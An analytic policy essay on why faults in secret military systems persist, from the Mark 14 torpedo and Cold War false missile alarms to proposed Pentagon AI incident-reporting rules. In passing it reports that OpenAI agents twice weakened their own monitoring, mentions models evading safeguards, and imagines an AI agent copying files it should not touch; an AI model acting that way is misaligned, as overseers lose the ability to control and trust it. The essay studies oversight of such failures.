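The Mark 14 was the US Navy's main submarine torpedo when the country entered the Second World War in December 1941. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that the Navy needed about 21 months of war to correct the torpedo's three serious faults. In the first weeks of the war, submarines defending Luzon in the Philippines fired at least 96 of these torpedoes in 45 attacks and sank three ships.

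The torpedo's Mark 6 exploder was highly secret. It could sense how a steel hull disturbed the earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead underneath the ship, where there was no armour. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, the Bureau hid the exploder by giving the fleet a dummy called the Mark 5, identical except for the magnetic feature, and not telling crews that the real one existed. Even the people working on it had only a vague idea of the project. A small group at the torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, did all the assembly and testing in seclusion.

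The Bureau reasonably worried that an enemy who knew about the exploder would develop countermeasures. But Britain, Germany and Italy had their own magnetic exploders before the war, so the secrecy did more to keep American sailors from learning about the device than to keep the idea from foreign engineers.

In May 1926 the Newport engineers sank an old submarine with the new exploder, and they did not use it in another destructive test before the war. Matthews counts two live shots in all, one of which failed. Two shots are too few to establish a success rate. An exploder that worked only one time in five would still succeed at least once in two shots 36 percent of the time. This weakens the defense of the Bureau in the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, which points out that the Bureau later required the same 50 percent success rate before putting the proximity fuze into production.

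In 1939 Newport reported that the exploder was going off too early and could not explain why. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that the engineers were not using proper tests. This is the best evidence in this case that secrecy did harm, because one outsider quickly found what the secluded group had missed. The corrections the Bureau ordered were inadequate, and it did not start training selected officers on the exploder until the summer of 1941.

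Crews complained soon after they began using the exploder in combat. They believed that about 10 percent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau estimated from combat reports that no more than 2 percent did. According to the Bureau, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet's submarines and destroyers on 24 July 1943 to switch off the magnetic feature, but Matthews dates the order to June. Submarines in the south-west Pacific, whose commander had helped to design the feature, kept using it until the spring of 1944.

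The other two faults are weaker evidence about secrecy. The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, but its depth control was not secret. Newport checked the depth with an instrument that misread the water pressure in the same way as the control, so the checks seemed to show that the control worked. A warning came in 1938, when practice torpedoes off California came up with mud on their noses from the sea floor 90 feet down, but the Bureau's representative gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood fired torpedoes through a fishing net in Australia to measure how deep they ran, and on 1 August the Navy finally told its crews about the error.

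The last fault was a firing pin that tended to jam when a torpedo hit a ship squarely. The pin was inside the Mark 6, but the dummy apparently had the same one, so secrecy did not hide the pin from the fleet. Sailors missed the fault because they set practice torpedoes to pass under the target, to avoid damaging the torpedo or the target. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but it was not strong enough for later, faster torpedoes. On the day of Nimitz's order, the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. The crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos exploded. Lockwood's staff then fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii, found the jam and made a lighter pin.

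Each fault also hid the next. While torpedoes were passing far beneath their targets, nobody expected the magnetic exploder to work. Correcting the depth exposed the early explosions, and switching off the magnetic feature exposed the full number of duds. In the model, p for each hidden fault was close to zero until the Navy had dealt with the previous one, so the delays added up instead of overlapping.

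Reports that did reach the Bureau often failed to persuade it. An expert it sent to Pearl Harbor in January 1942 blamed the crews in a report. Matthews quotes an officer who watched this expert secretly turn a torpedo's gyroscope backwards to test the crews, and who recalled that they had made no mistakes. Official statistics were also unreliable. In mid-1943 a submarine command listed nine failures of the contact exploder among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, a figure that the Bureau's own history describes as wrong.

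Orders made honest reporting harder. According to NavWeaps, many captains left port with their torpedoes' magnetic feature switched on, as instructed, and switched it off once out of sight of land. This protected their crews, but the captains could not easily report how well the torpedoes worked without the feature, because that would have meant admitting they had disobeyed orders.

Zimmerman (2013) quotes the historian Clay Blair's verdict that the fleet found and fixed each defect "over the stubborn opposition of the Bureau of Ordnance". The Bureau's own history denies any cover-up and blames misplaced confidence. It describes the exploder's complexity as almost as much at fault as secrecy and unrealistic tests. The Bureau had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though its history is frank about many other embarrassing matters.

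Secrecy probably let the magnetic fault last some years longer, since crews noticed it so quickly once they had the device. Yet the depth fault lasted from 1938 to 1942 without secrecy. Poor tests and a refusal to believe the users would have caused most of the trouble even if nothing had been secret.

### The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Missile warning systems advise people who then decide what to do, so they resemble decision support more than autonomous weapons. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, falsely showed a massive Soviet strike because software for simulating an attack had got into the live system. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

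The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, on what happened in Washington. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, heard by telephone that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in another call that other warning systems had detected nothing.

Newspapers reported the story within days, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a worried complaint on 14 November. The press accounts were incomplete, however, and sources wrongly told The New York Times that nobody had thought the warning urgent enough to notify senior officials.

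The alarms of 1980 had a different cause. On 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more. Bomber crews started their engines. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the alarm to a faulty circuit in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

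The error behind the false missile alert of 3 June 1980 had already occurred on 28 May, for six seconds, and officers had recognised an anomaly but taken no action. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, reports that after 3 June engineers changed the program to catch a repeat. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error, it happened again. The changed program did not identify it immediately, and bomber crews started their engines for a second time.

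NORAD then made more thorough repairs. It changed the format of its test messages so that they no longer looked like warnings, and installed a display that showed its officers what they were sending to other command posts, which they previously had no way of knowing. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) adds that NORAD built a separate site for testing software, which should prevent another alarm like the one in 1979. There is no public record of either fault recurring. But the National Security Archive cites the nuclear weapons expert Bruce Blair, who wrote that other warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off alerts.

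Publicity may have had little to do with the repairs. The commanders had good reason to want them, and investigators had identified the circuit before the two senators published anything. Before the alarms, GAO had warned the Air Force in published criticism that the computers were inadequate for NORAD, but the Air Force still accepted the deficient system in September 1979. In 1985 GAO told Congress that the repairs had cost over $16 million and that conditions were still generally similar to those it had found four years earlier.

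The senators' investigation revealed that before June 1980 nobody had kept records of the false information sent out by NORAD's computers or communications equipment, a gap that would matter to anyone trying to learn from small failures. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that such errors happened two or three times a year. The public did not learn of the 28 May alarm until 2012, but this secrecy did not prevent a repair, because the same circuit caused more alarms a few days later, and those became public.

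The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its satellites reported American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was wrong. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) states that only this officer stopped a retaliatory launch, which is probably too strong, since Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to fire. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov was reprimanded for not keeping the log up to date during the alarm, which gave other officers little encouragement to report false alarms. The public heard about the incident only in the 1990s.

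Historians can date the American repairs because the US government published them, but Soviet engineers may have corrected their satellites within weeks and told no outsiders. The comparison therefore does not establish that only the open country learned from its false alarms. It is much better evidence that secrecy keeps outsiders ignorant than that it delays repairs.

### The cases side by side

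The table lists these faults alongside those described earlier. The first evidence of a fault is often clear only in hindsight, so it does not show when a reasonable official should have acted.

| Fault | First evidence | Fix | Known repeats | What was secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 depth | 1938 | August 1942 (warning to crews) | Many | Nothing important |
| Mark 14 magnetic exploder | 1939 | July 1943 (switched off in most of the Pacific) | Many | The exploder's existence, until 1941 |
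| Mark 14 firing pin | Late 1930s | Autumn 1943 | Many | Little, since the dummy apparently had the same pin |
| NORAD test software | November 1979 | By May 1981 | None | How high the alert went |
| NORAD circuit | 28 May 1980 | By October 1980 | 3 and 6 June 1980 | The May alarm, until 2012 |
| Soviet satellites | September 1983 | Not public | Not public | The whole incident, until the 1990s |
| Patriot clock | February 1991 | 16 February 1991; Dhahran, 26 February | One fatal failure, before delivery | Little |
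| Patriot identification | By 1992 | Partial, by 2004 | Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003 | Much of the official findings |
| Watchkeeper landing logic | October 2014 | Unclear | November 2015 | Software details, for commercial reasons |
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 | November 2020 | Two fatal crashes | MCAS, which Boeing left out of the manuals |
| V-22 gearbox | Studies before November 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | No classification reported, but crews did not get the studies |
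| Minab target data | 2019 | Not public | Not public | The investigation's findings |

### Deeks, Sullivan and Ding on why faults last

The law professor Ashley Deeks argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that military AI is hard to check because even its developers often cannot explain its outputs, and because governments use it under national security secrecy. Congress, the courts and the public therefore struggle to find out whether officials are using it lawfully and competently.

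Deeks's argument is mainly about accountability, but it fits the simple model well. If users cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, p falls, and secrecy lowers it further while raising m. AI faults should then last longer than those of older weapons that were just as secret.

The first black box may be less of an obstacle to repair than it seems, though, because people can measure an error without understanding it. In August 1942 the Navy told its captains that the Mark 14 torpedo ran ten feet too deep. Nobody yet knew why, but the captains could set their torpedoes ten feet shallower. Similarly, testers can compare an AI model's labels with photographs of what was on the ground. They need access to both, which secrecy can prevent.

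Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, puts more weight on incentives. His *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026) starts from the view that AI will spread slowly through civilian life because firms are cautious and bear the consequences of their mistakes. Judges notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation, and applicants sue when a hiring program discriminates. Armed forces face less of this correction because taxpayers pay for failed projects, civilians on the battlefield suffer from mistaken strikes, and classification and the state secrets privilege keep the evidence out of court.

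Commanders may also never learn the truth about a strike. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, with confirmation bias a recurring problem. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy adds pressure to move fast by telling the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

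War does lead to some faults being corrected, however, because a soldier whose drone keeps missing has a more urgent reason to complain than most customers do. One of Sullivan's own examples, the "Test in Ukraine" programme, gives foreign companies almost instant feedback from combat. He points out that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer from the failures, but the manufacturers presumably learn a great deal. The argument about secrecy is stronger for targeting software, because the victims of an error cannot complain to the software's developers.

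In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a rival explanation based on how the Pentagon buys software. It has usually used the "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and write the program, and users try it only near the end. By then, changing the basic design costs too much, so a fault can remain even after users report it to the right people.

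In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Aegis did not display how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work this out by comparing readings during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued unsuccessfully for such a display in the 1970s. The Navy got only one meeting, lasting a few hours, to discuss the software requirements.

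The destroyer *John S. McCain*'s collision with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, which killed ten sailors, is an even better example for Ding because it involved little secrecy. The ship's touch-screen controls had confused the crew about which station was steering. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists when it modernised the system, and it surveyed its crews only after the accident. They overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

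NORAD's false alarms may fit Ding's explanation, which concerns whether users help to design the software. GAO blamed procedural errors and poor software design, and a NORAD officer, if asked in time, might well have wanted to see the messages that the command was sending out. GAO found no link between the alarms and the way the government bought computers, but it was examining procurement laws and regulations, not users' role in design.

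Secrecy and procurement can also be parts of the same problem. The Mark 14's users could not comment on the magnetic exploder during its design, because the Bureau had not told them it existed. They could comment only when it was too late, much as in a waterfall project. Sailors on the *McCain* also lost their say, although no such secret was involved.

### What the cases can separate

A fault can last for years without being classified, as the Mark 14's depth error did and the risks in the V-22's gearbox apparently did. Secrecy also does not always delay a repair. NORAD corrected the faulty circuit while keeping its first alarm from the public.

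These cases are much less useful for measuring the size of secrecy's effect. Most of the secret systems were also new, complicated and badly tested, and the officials who restricted information were often the ones who distrusted complaints. The Mark 14 comes closest to a fair comparison because it had secret and open faults in one weapon, but the faults differed in difficulty and hid one another.

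A worse defect is that the sample leaves out faults that stayed hidden, since researchers can study a secret failure only if somebody leaks it, declassifies it or publishes an investigation. Some of the hidden faults may still be killing people, in which case the known cases understate the harm. Others may have been trivial or fixed within a day, in which case the known cases exaggerate it. Outsiders can't tell which group is larger.

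The evidence also over-represents disasters. The model suggests that secrecy matters most when engineers must piece together several minor failures, but those cases rarely reach a newspaper or a congressional committee. Evidence from disasters may therefore miss the cases where secrecy does most harm.

The Pentagon could study this question better using its own records. For programs that run in both open and restricted versions, it could compare how long each version took to go from the first report of a fault to a repair on every copy. Without such a comparison, the fairest conclusion is that secrecy probably makes some faults last longer, especially where it keeps users and testers apart, but that weak testing and slow repair explain at least as much in publicly known cases.

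### One AI model in many places

Torpedoes of the same type share a design, and copies of an AI model share even more, because they are identical until somebody changes them. If a model misreads an abbreviation in one military command, it will probably misread it in every command that uses the model. Asking a colleague in another unit to check does not protect users if the colleague asks the same model.

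Wide adoption should make learning faster if people pool their reports. Suppose ten times as many people use the system in the earlier example, so that it fails 20 times a month. If half of the failures are reported to one place, the engineers have their three reports in about nine days instead of three months. But wide adoption is a danger to an organisation that does not share information. If the number of compartments also grows tenfold, from 4 to 40, and only a tenth of failures are reported, the fix still takes 60 months, and users suffer 1,200 failures instead of 120.

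A delay in correcting a fault does more harm when a system works faster. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) cites an intelligence official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude to the Maven Smart System raised it to 5,000. If a fault made one result in a thousand wrong and took ten days to correct, it would cause one error at 100 targets a day and 50 errors at 5,000. The error rate is invented, but the ratio would be the same at any rate.

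Copies do not stay identical, however. A version trained on classified data may lose an old fault or acquire a new one, so tests on the public model and reports from other programmes are weaker evidence about it. The simple model assumes that every compartment has the same fault, so it overstates the benefit of sharing between versions that have diverged. Repairs can also make a system worse. Steckler mentions developers who trained self-driving cars on data from crashes and found that the cars swerved so aggressively that they crashed more often. A fix that works for one version therefore needs testing on the others.

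A harder problem is that people may not realise the model was at fault. If an AI agent on a military network copies files it should not touch, security staff will probably look for a spy. If it proposes a bad target and an officer approves it, investigators may record the officer's mistake. According to Ding, the Navy's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* referred to the captain more than 70 times and never mentioned RCA, the company that built Aegis. The Bureau of Ordnance also blamed crews. Investigators can easily miss a model's fault because they are often right to blame people.

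A careless officer could plausibly explain one bad target, but if ten officers in ten commands make the same unusual mistake with the same software, the software is the better explanation. Someone has to see all ten cases to notice the pattern, and security compartments can prevent that. Officials who expect AI to misbehave may also make the opposite error and dismiss a real intrusion as a glitch, so they need the model's logs as well as a count of similar incidents.

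### Fast repairs and the enemy's use of faults

Armed forces sometimes fix software very quickly. In August 2021 the US Air Force planned the evacuation of Kabul with a program from Kessel Run, its own software unit. The operation involved 2,627 flights, far more than the program's designers had expected, and the program began to fail. Engineers worked with liaison officers in touch with the users, tested changes on a separate copy of the program, and had several repairs in place within 12 hours. Ding attributes the quick repairs to Kessel Run's practice of building software in short cycles with constant feedback from users.

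The Kabul case shows that a military organisation can fix software quickly when its users and engineers talk to each other. It is weaker evidence that faults in secret AI would be fixed as quickly. Everyone notices and reports a planning program that stops loading, whereas an intelligence summary that is plausible but wrong may go unnoticed for months. Kabul was also a single operation, in which the Air Force had a strong reason to prioritise the repair.

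The simple model also leaves out the enemy, who can use a published fault to cause more failures. Steckler mentions American marines who got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes or disguising themselves as trees. An enemy who read about these tricks could copy them quickly and easily.

To include this in the model, suppose that engineers need two months to repair the fault after they have their three reports, and that publishing the fault at that point lets an enemy raise the failure rate from 2 a month to 20. The open system has 6 failures before the reports are in and 40 during the repair, a total of 46. Four compartments with poor reporting have 120 failures before the reports are in and 4 during the repair, a total of 124. If the armed forces keep the fault from the enemy but share it among all their own users, the total is 10.

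These figures are also invented, and a cleverer enemy could reverse the order of the first two. Publication would be worse than the compartments if it let the enemy cause more than 59 failures a month. Private sharing is still best in both cases, as long as the warning reaches the users and does not leak.

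## Ways to learn from failures without publishing secrets

Several proposals aim to help armed forces learn from faults without revealing them to an enemy. In 2026 the US Congress considered bills that would require the Pentagon's staff and suppliers to report AI failures. Others would rely on reviewers with security clearances, publish findings in stages, or have rival states tell each other about accidents. None of these proposals would help with all five steps of learning.

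| Proposal | Noticing | Reporting | Investigating | Sharing | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House reporting programme | Little | Yes | Partly | If officials choose to | For the most widespread faults |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Little | By large suppliers | Little | No | No |
| Cleared reviewers | Sometimes | No | Yes | Through public summaries | By recommendation only |
| Graded release | No | No | No | Yes | No |
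| Autonomous incidents agreement | Sometimes | Between governments | No | Partly | No |

### A reporting programme inside the Pentagon

The plan for this programme appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee's May 2026 draft of part of the annual defence bill. Under the draft, the Defense Secretary would have to require prompt reports of any event in which an AI system:

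- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- materially degrades performance or reliability, either in real use or in a realistic test;
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The last item covers near misses, which the state laws on civilian AI mostly leave out. People would also have to report vulnerabilities, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The draft uses an existing legal definition of AI that includes systems making predictions and recommendations, so a targeting program counts as AI even if a person approves every strike. The chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship would almost certainly qualify. The outdated entry for the school in Minab might not, because a database entry is not an AI system, though Maven's failure to flag it could.

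An official chosen by the Secretary would collect the reports, look for trends and issue alerts. The draft also calls for a way to give analysts logs and model information promptly, which would help investigators tell a model's error from an operator's.

The rule on correction is the strongest part of the draft. If a fault needs a response across the whole department, the official must require a written plan and confirm that any fixes in it are in place before units go on using the system. A rule like this might have grounded the British Watchkeeper drone between its first two crashes. But the official decides which faults need a department-wide response, and for faults confined to one programme the draft requires only whatever response the Secretary considers appropriate.

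Compartments could still keep reports out of the system. The section that would create the reporting programme requires procedures to protect classified reports but does not mention special access programmes. If the official has no access to one, a report from inside it may never arrive, and nobody will notice that it describes the same fault as three reports from elsewhere. Congress could deal with this by requiring every special access programme that uses AI to admit a few of the official's staff.

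The draft also tries to make reporting safer. Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith, and the Pentagon could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone". This wording does not necessarily protect them from punishment for a mistake they admit. An analyst who admitted pasting secret intercepts into an unapproved chatbot could presumably still face discipline once investigators had confirmed it from the logs. Safety privilege and NASA's limited immunity for pilots offer more protection.

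Sharing lessons gets less attention. The official would issue alerts "as appropriate", but would not have to warn every unit that uses a faulty model or keep a list of which units use which models. Units may also ignore the lessons they receive. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in American training and doctrine.

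Congress would receive an annual unclassified report from 2027 to 2031, possibly with a classified annex, counting the incidents and describing the main trends and corrections. No federal programme currently monitors AI incidents comprehensively, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The programme would do little to help people notice faults, but another section of the draft might. That section would require the Pentagon to extend its policies, including Directive 3000.09, to AI that recommends or materially influences the use of force, with requirements for testing, auditable records and rapid revalidation. Faster revalidation would also shorten the period in which an enemy could exploit a known fault.

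None of this was law in early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). As of mid-October, the Senate version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Congress was still weighing additions on 3 December (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, December 2026). Lawmakers may have since changed the May draft, and negotiators could still drop the programme. Congress may decide soon, since the House agreed to the previous year's final text on 10 December and the president signed it eight days later (Congressional Research Service, *FY2026 NDAA*).

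### Reports from suppliers

In October 2026 senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed making the largest AI suppliers report too. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, explains that their bill would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. The Defense Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. Companies would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that it was material. Every 90 days they would have to certify that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

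That information would include past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. Because OpenAI supplies the Pentagon's classified networks, it would probably have had to report the two cases in which its agents weakened their own monitoring, whether or not it chose to publish them.

The threshold is high enough to exclude many makers of autonomous systems. It should cover the frontier AI companies, whose 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million each. But the L3Harris contract that the Pentagon paused after the drone boat accidents was worth nearly $20 million, so it would not have triggered the duty by itself.

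The seven-day deadline is also weak if it runs only from when a company discovers that a problem is material, because the company can delay by being slow to decide. Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), set the same deadlines but made this one harder to evade by starting it when a company found behaviour that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material".

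Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, information would flow only from companies to the Pentagon. The Pentagon would not have to tell a supplier that its model had failed on a classified network, so the engineers best able to fix the model might never find out.

Gillibrand's June bill would at least require the Secretary to notify both congressional armed services committees within seven days of receiving a company's report or discovering an incident inside the department. The reports would also go to several offices, including Cyber Command and the National Security Agency's AI security centre, but not automatically to the units using the model. Worrying behaviour would be reportable only if the company had not already disclosed it. Chatbots are well known to invent facts, so a supplier might not have had to report the mistake about the Chinese ship.

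Wiley's lawyers, who advise contractors, raised several objections to the House programme that also apply to the Senate bills. They called its definitions "incredibly broad", noted that it leaves some harms undefined, and thought its protection for people who report might disappoint contractors. They also expected companies to become more hesitant to show the government unfinished models. The last objection is the most serious, because faults are cheapest to fix before a product is finished. Congress could address it by giving companies longer to report faults in prototypes. Vague definitions are easier to deal with, and the June bill would require the Pentagon to publish examples of what to report within 90 days.

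The Banks–Gillibrand bill targets spying as much as faults. Banks told Vincent that it would help stop insider threats, and in Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* he said he had worked on legislation for such reporting in the defence bill. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June used similar language but offered contractors only voluntary guidance on insider threats and espionage. If counterintelligence officials write the final rules, they will probably ask companies more about who has access to a model's weights than about how often the model makes errors, such as misidentifying a truck.

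### Reviewers with security clearances

Inspectors general, GAO and congressional committees can already examine secret failures, as long as officials let them see the evidence.

The Pentagon's inspector general normally has access to all the department's records, but the Defense Secretary can stop an investigation that requires sensitive operational plans or intelligence when necessary to protect national security. The law requires a notice to Congress within 30 days, so lawmakers would know that the Secretary had blocked an inquiry. The president can also dismiss an inspector general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others.

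Inspectors general can only recommend changes, but Congress can turn a recommendation into law. The Pentagon's inspector general found that Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal had created a significant security risk. Lawmakers then added a requirement to the 2026 defence bill that senior defence officials have more secure phones, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

GAO can sue an agency that refuses to hand over records, but not if the records concern an activity that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo drew on intercepted communications, so GAO might be unable to force the Pentagon to hand over the chatbot's logs.

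Committees can withhold money. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the 2026 defence bill held back part of Hegseth's travel budget until Congress received unedited videos of strikes on alleged drug boats. He was due to provide the armed services committees with video on 17 December, the day the Senate passed the bill. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's version of the 2027 bill also restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

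This method works only when lawmakers know what to ask for. They knew about the videos, but they cannot demand a fault report they have never heard of. Congress could address this by requiring automatic notice whenever a command suspends an AI system because of a fault. The 2026 act requires a similar notice when the Pentagon waives Directive 3000.09 for a weapon. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the Pentagon must tell congressional committees about the waiver, the reason for it, and how long it will last.

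A standing panel of outside experts with clearances could also investigate failures and publish summaries. The United States has tried this with surveillance. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published a detailed report on a foreign intelligence programme after persuading the agencies to declassify many of the facts. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. A panel on military AI would need members whom the president could not easily dismiss, and even then the Pentagon could refuse them access to a compartmented programme.

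Panels can also publish too little, as the Defense Science Board did in its public findings on the Patriot. Congress could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what every summary must cover, such as the type of fault, whether investigators checked similar systems, and whether anyone had acted on an earlier warning. Readers would then notice if officials removed one of these items.

### Publishing the fault without the details

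Different people need different amounts of information about a fault. Take the hypothetical software that mistakes water tankers for missile launchers. The Pentagon could divide what it knows like this:

| Reader | What they would learn |
|---|---|
| Every unit with the software | Which version is affected, and not to trust its launcher label without checking the video |
| Allies with the software | The same warning |
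| Cleared engineers | The footage, the sensor settings and the cause |
| The public | An update made a vision model confuse a civilian vehicle with a military one |

The public version omits the vehicle, the product and the sensor, which are the details an enemy would most want. Other developers could still use it to check whether their own updates introduce similar errors.

Officials must choose which details to remove based on who will read the warning. The 1991 warning about the Patriot's clock left out how many hours the system could safely run, which was the figure crews needed. A warning vague enough for the public can be useless to a soldier. Under the mosaic argument, an enemy could also piece together secrets from many vague notices, so somebody should review them together before release.

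The Pentagon could publish more once a repair is complete. Under the White House order, an official who classifies information must set a date or event for declassifying it. The official could choose the day the last user receives the repaired software, instead of the usual ten years. Civilian security researchers often set a fixed deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, which pressures the company to hurry.

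A fixed deadline would be more dangerous in war, because the enemy could attack any unit still waiting for the repair. The Pentagon would need a way to extend the deadline, preferably with approval from someone outside the office that bought the system, so that extensions don't become routine. The Army's individual Patriot scores were still secret eight years after the Gulf War.

Someone also has to do the sorting and editing. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI for this. Lawrence reports that the Pentagon will begin a small deployment of an Air Force system called ACME within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which specially authorised officials have traditionally made.

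ACME could be especially useful for fault reports. Hundreds of officials now make classification decisions, and two of them may classify the same fault differently, so that one unit can read about it and another cannot. A shared reference would make such conflicts less common. The researcher Josh Wallin told Lawrence that most information is probably not sensitive enough for a misclassification to matter much.

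But ACME could also repeat a mistake across the whole department. If it learned to treat every mention of a sensor as secret, it would over-classify fault reports. Wrongly clearing secret pages would be worse. If the Pentagon eventually used ACME on the backlog of 140 million paper pages, and it wrongly cleared one page in a thousand, the Pentagon would release 140,000 pages by mistake. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use. Better labels also wouldn't give anyone access to a compartment, so ACME would leave the hardest barrier to sharing in place.

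### Telling allies and rivals

Allies that use the same software need the same warnings, but governments hesitate to send them. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, finds it unclear how open states are willing to be about military AI, even with close allies. States fear losing a technical advantage, and too much detail could show an enemy how to corrupt a system's data. Marijan also points out that some states have disclosed approximate numbers of nuclear warheads to build trust. That is encouraging, but describing a fault might show an enemy how to defeat a system, which a warhead count does not do. It is therefore more realistic to expect states to share a warning to stop using a function than to share test results.

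Rivals have sometimes exchanged information about accidents too. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. It requires ships to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals, and it bans simulating attacks by aiming weapons. The navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through naval attachés, and their officers meet every year to review them.

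The agreement lets the navies discuss what a ship did without revealing how its equipment works. But it did not end dangerous behaviour. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would set rules for how such systems behave near each other, especially at sea and in the air, and help governments judge whether a person had intended what a drone did. Intent is harder to judge with a drone than with a crewed ship, because a drone has no crew to answer a radio call and a software update can change its behaviour overnight.

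If a state's drone malfunctions and strays over a border, the state might tell its adversary, who may otherwise mistake the drone for an attack and shoot back. The state may also want the drone returned, or hope for the same courtesy when the adversary's drone goes astray. It could also learn about the malfunction, because the adversary's radar may have recorded what the drone did after the state lost contact with it.

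States also have reasons to lie. A state that sent a drone to test an enemy's defences can call the intrusion a malfunction, and a state whose drone really failed may deny it to avoid looking weak. Suppose a government believes that one in five drones crossing its border is a deliberate probe. If every drone's owner blames a malfunction, hearing that explanation leaves the estimate at 20 percent. If owners give it for every real malfunction but only a quarter of probes, hearing it lowers the estimate to about 6 percent. An owner can make the explanation more believable by doing something that a deliberate intruder would rather avoid, such as grounding every drone of the same type.

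A government can truthfully admit an accident but give the wrong cause. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, killing nobody. Two days later, after Pakistan had announced the crash, India blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August its air force said that three officers had not followed procedures, and the government dismissed them. The early admission probably helped to calm the crisis, but an engineer who relied on it would have looked for a technical fault instead of a failure to follow procedures.

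Governments can also close these channels when they are most needed. In August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended its regular talks with the United States about safety at sea, and did not resume them until 2024.
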